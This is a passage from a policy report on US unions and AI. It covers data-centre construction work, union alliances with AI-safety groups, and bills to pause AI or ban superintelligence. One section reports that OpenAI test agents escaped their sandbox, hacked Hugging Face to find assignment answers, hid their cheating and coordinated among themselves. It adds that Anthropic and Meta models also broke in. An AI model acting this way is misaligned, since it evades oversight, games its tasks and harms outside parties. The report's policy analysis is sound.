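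The resolution does not call for a halt, so the construction unions got what they most needed. Other unions got support for protecting households from higher bills. Nelson told Bloomberg Law that the resolution still fell short, and wanted all the unions to meet and discuss how AI was affecting each industry. The nurses' union remains free to support the Sanders bill.

Shuler argues that the country can have data centres and protect communities. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO similarly told Axios that companies can build them responsibly and that hospitals and universities need them. This is a good answer to complaints about water and electricity, which a company can fix if it spends enough, but not to objections about what AI will do. Customers could still use a data centre that a union crew built responsibly to replace teachers.

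State federations and legislators have begun writing similar conditions. The Washington State Labor Council's resolution, WSLC (2026), supports wider construction incentives but would require operators that receive tax breaks or faster permits to report their progress on the resolution's goals. MultiState reports that Michigan legislators proposed making data centres meet labour standards before they qualify for special electricity rates. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that Shapiro's proposed standards for Pennsylvania, which he wrote with union leaders, require developers to submit information on their workforce.

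### How many jobs, and for how long

The unions' main argument is about work, and the available figures support it better in some places than in others.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Data centres' share of US construction spending, April 2026 | 2.3% |
| Union share of data-centre construction | About one-third |
| Union share of all construction workers, 2025 | About 11% |
| Data centres' share of union members' work hours, Columbus area | At least 40% |
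| Data centres' share of work hours, IBEW Local 26, Washington area | At least 50% |
| Permanent data-centre workers nationwide, 2024 | 23,000 |

The union share of data-centre work comes from a survey by the Associated General Contractors, an employers' group. The two local figures are union officials' estimates. The count of permanent workers is from Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centres, as cited in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026).

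These figures imply that data centres provide around 7 percent of the country's union construction work, if they need about as many workers per dollar as other projects. A national moratorium would therefore take a modest part of their work from most construction unions but would severely harm a few, such as Local 26, which could lose half its hours. The national estimate leaves out the power stations and transmission lines that utilities are building to supply data centres. A boilermakers' local in south-western Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that it now had a class of more than 200 apprentices, after taking on none for four years.

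The largest projects need thousands of construction workers. NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* covers the Stargate site in Michigan, which developers are building for OpenAI and Oracle under a union agreement. The unions expect more than 2,500 workers to build it, and Jacobin reports that about 700 were on site by June 2026. When the state announced the project in 2025, it expected about 450 permanent jobs there.

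The United States has more than 4,000 data centres, so 23,000 permanent workers would average about six per centre. Many of the centres are small, and the count may miss guards and cleaners who work for contractors, but a finished data centre employs far fewer people than its construction did.

Union electricians always finish one building and move to the next, so they need a steady supply of projects. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that without construction they are "basically on unemployment" until the benefits run out. Critics often present the temporary nature of data centre construction jobs as a decisive objection. It is a good argument against a mayor who gives up decades of tax revenue for jobs, but a much weaker one against an electricians' union.

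IBEW Local 1837's *Articles from IBEW News* describes one proposed project that would provide four years of steady work and let the union recruit more than 300 apprentices. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes about five years, so these recruits would need work on another project to qualify. If the AI boom ended suddenly, the unions would have trained thousands of people for work that no longer existed.

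The current shortage of workers somewhat weakens the case against a moratorium. OpenAI says it needs 20 percent more skilled tradespeople than the country has today, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). If electricians are that scarce, many who lost work because of a ban could find other jobs. But some would have to travel or accept non-union pay, and part of the shortage would disappear along with the data centres. The IBEW is right that its members would lose work under a ban, though probably fewer jobs than the cancelled sites would have provided.

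### Would a ban slow frontier AI?

A ban in one town would hardly affect the leading laboratories. Training doesn't have to happen near a model's users, so a developer can look for land and power in the next county or state. Mark McManus, the plumbers' president, told Levy that data centres "would still be getting built". Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums by March 2026, yet in April private spending on data-centre construction was running at about $50 billion a year, more than four times its 2020 level. Much of that money was for projects that towns had approved earlier, so newer bans may not have affected spending yet.

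Restrictions in several large states would matter more. A company that can't build in New York can go to Texas, but not if Texas has stopped approvals too. Each refusal leaves fewer sites with enough electricity, and a year's delay matters to a laboratory that plans to train a new model every few months. Such restrictions are still an unreliable way to slow AI, because a governor can lift a ban as soon as electricity prices fall.

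A national moratorium would stop companies from moving data centre projects to another state, but they could still move them abroad. Shuler told Mueller there was "always the threat" of companies offshoring the work. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean every country. The ban would make it hard for American companies to move construction overseas, but it would also anger allies and wouldn't stop China from building with its own chips.

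Laboratories could also keep training models in their existing data centres, for example by switching chips from serving customers to training. The ban on upgrades would limit this, because laboratories could no longer install newer and faster chips there. So the bill would probably slow frontier AI noticeably after a year or two, but it would not stop anybody from training a more powerful model in the meantime.

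After the moratorium, Sanders wants officials to approve AI products before their release. Safety campaigners would notice that this review would come too late if a model escaped control, or helped somebody steal dangerous information, while it was still inside the laboratory. Limiting the training itself would be a better response to fears of superintelligence, and Sanders has since addressed training in a separate bill with Representative Greg Casar.

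### Bargaining over the AI itself

Some on the left think the construction unions could demand more than work. Jacobin argues that public opposition to AI puts them in a strong position to make demands over safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. Workers Vanguard goes much further, calling for the workers who build and run data centres to win control of the technology for workers and communities.

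The unions have leverage, but it is temporary. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes skilled labour as a constraint on AI as serious as chips and electricity. Once the electricians have finished a site, however, the owner needs only a few of them to keep it running.

Strikes would be a poor way for construction unions to press AI companies on safety. An electrician on a data-centre site usually works for a contractor, and federal law bans most strikes meant to pressure a company other than the strikers' employer. Project labour agreements normally prohibit strikes as well. A union could legally strike a contractor over wages once their agreement expired, but it probably could not legally strike to make OpenAI test a model more carefully.

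The unions' political support is easier to withhold. Before speaking for a project at a council meeting, they could ask its future tenant to promise, for example, independent safety tests or payments to workers its software displaces. Robert Bair, president of Pennsylvania's building trades council, already advises towns to bargain this way over school funding and changes to a project, according to the Associated Press.

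A city could then write some of these promises into its permit. The AI Now Institute's *Enshrine Labor Demands into Law* recommends that states make permits depend on binding labour standards and penalise developers that fail to meet them. The proposal concerns the quality of data-centre jobs, but a planning office would find it much harder to check a condition on how a company trains its models.

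The main obstacle to construction unions setting conditions on AI is that the benefits would go to other people. Electricians would be risking their own work to protect call-centre staff, teachers or the public, and a developer that found their demands excessive could hire non-union contractors, who already build most data centres. By contrast, when the West Coast dockers gave up their work rules for money, the money went to dockers. There is no sign so far that a construction union has made its support for a data centre conditional on how the company develops or uses AI.

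## Joint declarations and campaigns with AI-safety organisations

Relations between unions and AI-safety organisations changed quickly. In October 2023 the AFL-CIO and other federations complained that the British government's AI summit concentrated on remote "existential risks". In March 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed a declaration alongside AI-safety campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence, as did teachers' and actors' unions, which have no data-centre work to lose. By early May the Future of Life Institute had in turn signed a letter to Congress about workers' rights.

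### The New Orleans meeting

The declaration came out of a private meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that about 90 people came at Max Tegmark's invitation, and that none knew who else would be there until they walked in. It dates the meeting to early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which includes the programme, gives 26–28 January.

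The meeting's rules kept the guest list private, but the programme has biographies of about 100 people, including the institute's staff and the event crew. Guests included people from PauseAI US, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, several religious groups and Steve Bannon's programme War Room. Only one person, Sunny Glottmann of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, is listed with a union body. The list may be incomplete, because it is alphabetical and stops at T, and Nguyen mentions union representatives in the plural. The Future of Life Institute also brought its labour outreach officer, Wes McEnany, which suggests that it was looking for union support.

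The institute invited nobody from the AI industry in 2026. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen companies' interests dominate other conferences. In 2017, by contrast, the institute had written 23 principles for AI research at a conference full of technologists. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run rival AI companies or laboratories, endorsed those principles. Unions had objected to the British summit partly because the builders of frontier systems were helping to shape the rules, and leaving the companies out in 2026 removed that objection.

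The coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and finalised it after gathering in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, couldn't attend but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that she had talked a lot with Tegmark over the preceding months, and that his institute's views turned out to be very similar to her union's "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools.

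In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson describes the discussions for the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious organisation that signed the declaration. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, opened by accusing AI companies of a "race to replace" people instead of building tools for them. The guests then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, and how it would affect human dignity, privacy and freedom. In the discussion of wealth and power, they named unions as one of the forces that could stop companies from presenting AI as inevitable.

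Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94 percent of those present, according to Nguyen, which means that about five people withheld it. Such agreement between socialists and Trump supporters is unusual, but the institute had chosen the guests, and they were voting on principles of a sentence or two each that did not specify costs or enforcement. Some organisations that sent people to New Orleans, including the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Roosevelt Institute, do not appear among those that endorsed the text.

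### What the 33 principles cover

The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026. The final text on the campaign's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles under five headings. Dawn counted 34, probably because the text in the New Orleans programme lists one principle, on companies' honesty about what their systems can do, under two headings.

The five headings group the principles by the values they protect. The table below sorts them by whose demands they meet. A few principles could reasonably go in another row.

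| Whose demands | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | 7 | Superintelligence; off-switches; dangerous designs; review before development; independent safety standards; criminal penalties for executives; keeping humanity's future options open |
| Workers | 6 | Shared prosperity; democratic decisions about major changes; freedom of speech and association; personal data; data on emotions; responsibility of those who deploy AI |
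| Both | 8 | Human control (two principles); honesty about capabilities; no exemptions or bailouts; trustworthiness; liability of developers and deployers; companies' influence over regulators; explanations of failures |
| Neither in particular | 12 | Family bonds; child protection; children's development; chatbot testing; labelling; AI posing as human; addiction; legal personhood; monopolies; useful products; users' dependence on AI; loyalty to clients |

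The biggest group of principles mainly concerns children, families and consumers. These principles gave churches and bereaved parents a reason to sign, and teachers had an obvious interest in several of them.

The six principles for workers are very general. Only one of the 33 uses the word "work", and it requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and society. None mentions unions, bargaining, pay, layoffs or retraining, even though the guests in New Orleans had discussed unions and lost jobs. Only the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute wrote itself, mentions replacing people in most jobs. Copyright and digital replicas, on which SAG-AFTRA has fought hardest, are also missing.

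Under the declaration, the warehouse worker whom software ranked near the bottom could see and correct her data, and her employer couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the software. It should also be possible to find out why the system had harmed her. But she would have no right to advance notice of the monitoring or to an appeal, and no union to negotiate the hourly target.

The declaration's principles on human control would help workers less than they seem to. The signers want humans to choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. AFL-CIO delegates used the same words in Resolution 7 that June, but they wanted working people to choose. A warehouse owner is human, so one who freely lets software pick which workers to dismiss has arguably complied with the declaration.

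The demands on developers are more specific. The signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These are essentially the same conditions as in the Statement on Superintelligence. The AFT and SAG-AFTRA signed as organisations, accepting a demand that had previously come mostly from scientists and public figures. The text doesn't define superintelligence or include a pause, so companies could go on training more powerful models as long as nobody counted them as superintelligent.

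Two other principles might affect laboratories sooner. One prohibits designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. According to Richardson, Aguirre pointed out at the New Orleans meeting that models such as Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve their own code. Whether that would break the rule depends on the meaning of "autonomously", and a company whose engineers approved each change could claim to comply.

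The other principle requires outside review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. The reviewers would need the authority to prohibit development, and California's SB 53 gives nobody that authority. The principle would also cover models still in training, which the tests in the AFL-CIO's programme might not.

### Who signed for labour

On 4 March, Hardin named three labour organisations among the supporters: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA. Nguyen first reported, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, but later corrected this. The Tech Institute gives the federation technical advice but does not set its policy, and neither the convention nor the Executive Council appears to have voted on the declaration. The Tech Institute's signature is the closest the federation has come to a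 position on superintelligence, but it does not bind the federation or its affiliates.

Nguyen also includes a "Screen Writers Guild" among the signers. The published list contains no union by that name and neither branch of the Writers Guild of America. She probably meant SAG-AFTRA, which represents performers.

The list of organisations has since grown to roughly 300 entries, some of them duplicates. It includes ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as a travel website and a German network that studies extraterrestrial intelligence. The AFT and SAG-AFTRA are the only major American unions on it. The Teamsters, the National Education Association, National Nurses United and all the construction unions are absent. National Nurses United did, however, endorse the Sanders bill on data centres, whose findings cite warnings about human extinction.

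Weingarten also signed as an individual, as did SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and about ten actors who gave the union as their affiliation, several of whom sit on its boards. SAG-AFTRA had supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, so signing was less of a departure for it than for the Tech Institute.

### The unions' letter to Congress

In April 2026 the labour movement organised its own letter to Congress. Forty organisations signed it, led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two smaller groups, We Build Progress and Workshop. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names after it was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), which recorded the additions on 7 May.

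The signers wanted a federal law that would give every worker minimum protection from employers' use of AI, covering rights, privacy, discrimination and job losses. States could go further, so the law would be "a floor, not a ceiling". They argued that a rigid national framework would soon be out of date. They condemned the White House's March framework and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and blamed both on the industry's influence. The letter gives few details of the law they wanted. The signers praised existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour-market data, and asked a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who knew about labour.

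They did not mention superintelligence, a pause or catastrophic risk. As evidence of public support for "AI safety measures", they cited a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep existing AI security rules. The poll doesn't show which dangers people had in mind, and neither does the AI safety statistic that the AFL-CIO often cites.

The Future of Life Institute could sign without compromising its position. Its staff had lobbied against preemption in 2025, and a federal minimum that let states go further would leave room for state laws on frontier AI as well as on hiring and dismissal. Several of the original 40 had sent people to New Orleans, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies on AI policy.

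| Organisation | Declaration, 4 March 2026 | Letter to Congress, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | No | Yes |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Yes | Yes, as a leader |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes |
| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | No |
| Writers Guild of America West | No | Yes |
| AFSCME, Communications Workers, SEIU, United Food and Commercial Workers, California School Employees Association | No | Yes |
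| Encode | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, as organiser | Yes, by 7 May |
| ControlAI and PauseAI | Yes | No |

Only seven organisations are on both lists. The other three are Public Citizen, a consumer group, and two organisations concerned with technology and the media. Far more unions signed the letter, including some of the AFL-CIO's biggest affiliates. They may have found it easier to sign because it covered only subjects they already agreed on. The AFL-CIO itself could sign for the same reason, since its policy already called for worker protection and opposed preemption. ControlAI and PauseAI had less reason to sign a letter about employers.

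### Advertising, polling and the Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute had just begun an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human when it released the declaration. It planned to spend up to $8 million on the campaign. The first advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which were due to elect a senator that November. As a charity, the institute could raise voters' concern about AI but could not support or oppose candidates.

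The two campaigns share a mailing list, which visitors can join through the declaration's website. There is no sign that unions helped pay for the advertisements. The full budget is about 26 cents per resident of the five states, while the industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on preemption in 2025, according to the April letter. Unions could have helped in ways the institute could not, because they can legally endorse candidates and have members who knock on doors.

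The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February. Respondents preferred human control to fast, lightly regulated development by eight to one. According to the poll summary for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 89 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump voters chose human control. But few people would choose fast, lightly regulated development over keeping humans in charge. The 69 percent who wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe are better evidence for the campaign, because that statement describes a policy. Still, the result doesn't show how many would support a ban if it delayed new medicines or if China refused to join.

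On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people came to hear politicians, actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Days earlier, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development.

Liz Shuler and Weingarten were both scheduled to speak, according to Common Dreams (2026). Neither Common Dreams nor NPR quotes them or confirms that they appeared, and there seems to be no other public record of a speech by either. Their names on the programme suggest that both were willing to appear alongside the safety campaigners, but are not evidence that Shuler supported a ban on superintelligence there.

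The politicians' speeches are better documented. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a complete ban on superintelligence and for a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to that effect on 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). Casar told the Assembly that nobody could win an AI arms race. Sanders wanted Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty. Bannon, who spoke immediately after Sanders, wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China.

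These positions are hard to combine. A treaty would require the two countries to share at least some information about their laboratories' work, and China would be less likely to agree to one while the United States was expelling its scientists. Bannon had endorsed the declaration, but none of its 33 principles settles how to deal with China. Opponents also raise China more often than any other subject. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium that week, arguing that China would overtake the United States.

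Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the New Orleans meeting, told Nguyen in March that he could foresee no political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. The day before the Assembly, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". As the Assembly met, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

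### What signing committed a union to do

Neither text is a contract, and the signatories promised no money, lobbying or votes. Nobody checks whether they act on the principles. In the document that the Future of Life Institute dated to the New Orleans meeting, they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, a phrase missing from the version on the declaration's website. With that wording, an organisation could sign while disliking how a particular principle was phrased. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, supported the declaration's vision but said that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

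The signatories later acted in different ways. After the Tech Institute signed, the AFL-CIO did not make a ban on superintelligence one of its public priorities, and the AI policy that delegates adopted in June doesn't mention the subject.

The AFT went further than the declaration. Weingarten has since said that warnings of AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, and her union has called for a pause. But the union has kept its academy for teachers, for which AI companies promised $23 million. Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* mentioned the money when it reported her criticism of AI that April. Accepting the money doesn't break any of the 33 principles. The signers oppose AI companies' undue influence over the rules that govern them, but they didn't promise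 to refuse the companies' donations.

Weingarten argued for signing as a way to put pressure on legislators, telling Nguyen that her union might have been able to push child safety alone, but that legislators would be more nervous if they faced several unions, religious groups and some conservatives together. This makes sense when the partners want the same vote. In 2025, unions and safety campaigners could both ask senators to strike the moratorium on state AI laws, whatever else they disagreed about. Union support for a bill to ban superintelligence would be harder to secure, because a union would have to give it time and favours that it could otherwise use on layoffs or monitoring. The declaration does not oblige the AFT or SAG-AFTRA to work for such a bill.

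## Which unions support a pause or a ban on superintelligence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking for slower development, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind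 and xAI agreed. Union leaders who worried about frontier AI could now cite the heads of the companies developing it.

### Weingarten's call for a pause

The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, has gone further than the AFL-CIO. In May 2026 she still deferred to the federation on data centres. On 24 September VitalLaw reported that she had told policymakers AI safety "must be the priority". On 1 December she asked for development to stop.

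Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, called for "an immediate pause" in developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until there were "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards". She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, by which she means AI systems that independently improve their own capabilities and could get beyond human control. She set no condition for ending that prohibition.

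Her reason is a trend more than any one accident. She argues that AI is developing faster than people can learn to understand or control it, that some of the people who warn about this work for the developers, and that the government treats oversight as an obstacle to innovation. The developers' latest warnings had come the day before, when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each published an essay on limits to AI.

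The pause would not affect most AI in schools and hospitals. Weingarten contrasts dangerous autonomous systems with tools that help a teacher teach or a nurse care for a patient, and her union is keeping its training academy, which AI companies help to fund. But she sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, and doesn't say who would decide which systems are dangerous enough to pause. Because she includes deployment, the pause could, if read strictly, also cover models that customers already use.

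Her condition for ending a pause would probably take a long time to meet, possibly years. She points to the AFT's own standard for schools, under which AI companies must make binding commitments on pupils' data and safety and have them independently certified. A certifier can check whether a company trains its models on children's essays, but there is no agreed test to show that a much more powerful model will stay under human control.

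The call for a pause is Weingarten's own position as president. She writes "I am calling", and mentions no vote by the union's delegates or its executive council. The AFT's convention meets in even-numbered years, so delegates could not normally adopt the pause as policy until 2028, although the council could act sooner. The union itself did sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, which demands a prohibition on superintelligence.

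Weingarten also has a financial argument that safety campaigners seldom make. On 15 September the AFT wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, asking for an investigation into the AI industry's debts, which it thinks could threaten teachers' pensions if the boom collapses. However, a sudden pause could also cause a collapse. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and the buyers were presumably paying for models it has not yet built. A union that wants both a pause and safe pensions would need to consider how gradually the pause should begin.

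### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of less powerful but still advanced systems. The bill would put into law most of what Weingarten later asked for.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That might have covered a model as good as a competent programmer, translator and lawyer, which would have made some existing products arguably illegal. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence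 ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the later text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but regulators would still have to decide which tasks to count and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it were no better than people at anything else. A model that was mediocre at law and medicine but could design and spread a deadly virus might fall under this part of the ban.

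The pause has a more exact limit. According to Stan, it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The limit is therefore close to the 2023 letter's, which was GPT-4 itself, but laboratories have since gone far beyond it. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose large-scale risks. It places extra duties on developers who cross the limit, whereas this bill would require them to stop.

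A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because a developer can calculate how much a model will use before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A model just below the limit in 2028 could be more capable than one well above it in 2023.

The pause would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Its length would depend heavily on who was president. Donald Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, could appoint people who shared his view and approve weak rules within months. A hostile Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. Weingarten's condition, that somebody independent verify the safeguards, would protect better against weak rules.

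After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before releasing each model. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that chartered companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Casar said the bill also bans "AI building AI", along with models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, deceive people or try to escape oversight. Officials could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

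People who recklessly broke the law, including company decision-makers, could go to prison for up to 20 years, a figure the sponsors took from the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve permanently. A company could also have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

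The sponsors had the July attack in mind. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing, and they quote messages the agents sent each other, including "We should obey collective".

The sponsors' press release of 23 September, which the news site Orlando Advocate reprinted, names no union as a supporter. The Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions experts and employees of AI companies. A union may have endorsed the bill later or less publicly, but unions did back other bills from the same two politicians. National Nurses United endorsed Sanders's data-centre moratorium. Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax some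 uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, has support from the AFT and AFSCME, according to his office. Weingarten joined the press call to announce it.

The superintelligence bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Like the data-centre bill, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where the Democratic majorities may give it a hearing. Trump could still veto it.

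### The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Three narrower bills, none of which would impose a general pause, had better prospects at the end of 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, make developers submit advanced models for evaluation, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
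|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sanders, Casar | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff |
| Main control | Ban on superintelligence; pause; then charters | Audits, without binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards | Licence before release |
| Who tests models | New federal department | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations |
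| Recursive self-improvement | Banned, according to Casar | No direct rule | Regulator can limit it | No direct rule |

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Such a halt would apply to one company, after officials had found the danger.

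The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them. Testing before internal use matters because the developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was still testing them. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim damages without showing that the developer intended the attack.

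The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in research. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to tackle recursive self-improvement directly, although Casar had said in September that his bill banned it. The draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, including the Republican Celeste Maloy.

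The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Weingarten's pause would cover those 18 months, because developers would have to wait for the safeguards. A supporter of the draft could answer that a law with a Republican sponsor that mostly takes effect after 18 months is better than a pause that Congress never passes.

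Unions' views on the three bills are much harder to establish than their views on preemption. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only in the week before 4 December, and the SAFE draft appeared the same week, so unions had little time to respond. In June, the SEIU joined more than 130 groups in a letter to congressional leaders opposing an earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* shows that the groups objected to the federal limits on state laws. Trahan has since dropped those limits, so the letter doesn't show what the SEIU thinks of her revised bill or of a pause.

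### Where the other unions stand

The most relevant dated statements and actions of the main unions are mostly about workplaces, data centres or state laws.

| Union | Statement or action | Does it call for a pause or a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| AFT | Weingarten's post, 1 December 2026; declaration, 4 March | Pause, from its president; conditional ban, from the union |
| SAG-AFTRA | Declaration, 4 March 2026 | Conditional ban on superintelligence; no pause |
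| National Nurses United | Endorsed Sanders's data-centre moratorium in 2026 | Neither directly, though the bill is partly meant to slow AI |
| AFL-CIO | Resolution 7, June 2026 | Neither |
| SEIU | Letter against preemption, June 2026 | Neither |
| Communications Workers of America (CWA) | Letter to Congress on workers' rights, April 2026 | Neither |
| United Auto Workers (UAW) | Shawn Fain at Sanders's press conference, 16 April 2026 | Neither; he said human beings "have to come first" |
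| Teamsters | Campaign for human operators in autonomous vehicles, 2026 | Neither |
| Building trades | Electricians' memo, May 2026; alliance with OpenAI, 28 September | Neither; they oppose data-centre moratoriums |

"Neither" describes only the statement in that row, and the union may still have a view. Officers may have discussed a pause in private or in a speech that got no national coverage. Most of these unions' positions on a pause are unknown.

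SAG-AFTRA signed its demand four months before the Hugging Face attack, so it was not reacting to the events of that summer.

The nurses are harder to classify. They endorsed a data-centre bill that Sanders presents partly as a pause in AI, but Jamie Brown's objections in April were about health and the environment. If every data centre ran on clean power and used little water, those objections would mostly disappear, but supporters of a pause would be just as worried. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that nurses want AI training to stop.

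The Tech Institute's signature on the declaration doesn't establish the AFL-CIO's position on a pause, and neither does Liz Shuler's opposition to a data-centre moratorium. Weingarten's call for a pause has made the question harder for the federation to avoid, because she leads one of its largest affiliates while other affiliates are working with OpenAI to get data centres built.

A pause would threaten the construction unions' future work, because companies that can't train larger models would need fewer large sites. But the unions have not publicly argued that frontier training must continue regardless of the danger. They could even support the slower pace that OpenAI, their new ally, says it wants. That would help the safety campaigners somewhat, though much less than support for a pause would.

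### The developers' alternative and the case against a pause

Amodei's latest proposal shows how far one developer will go without accepting a pause. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable.

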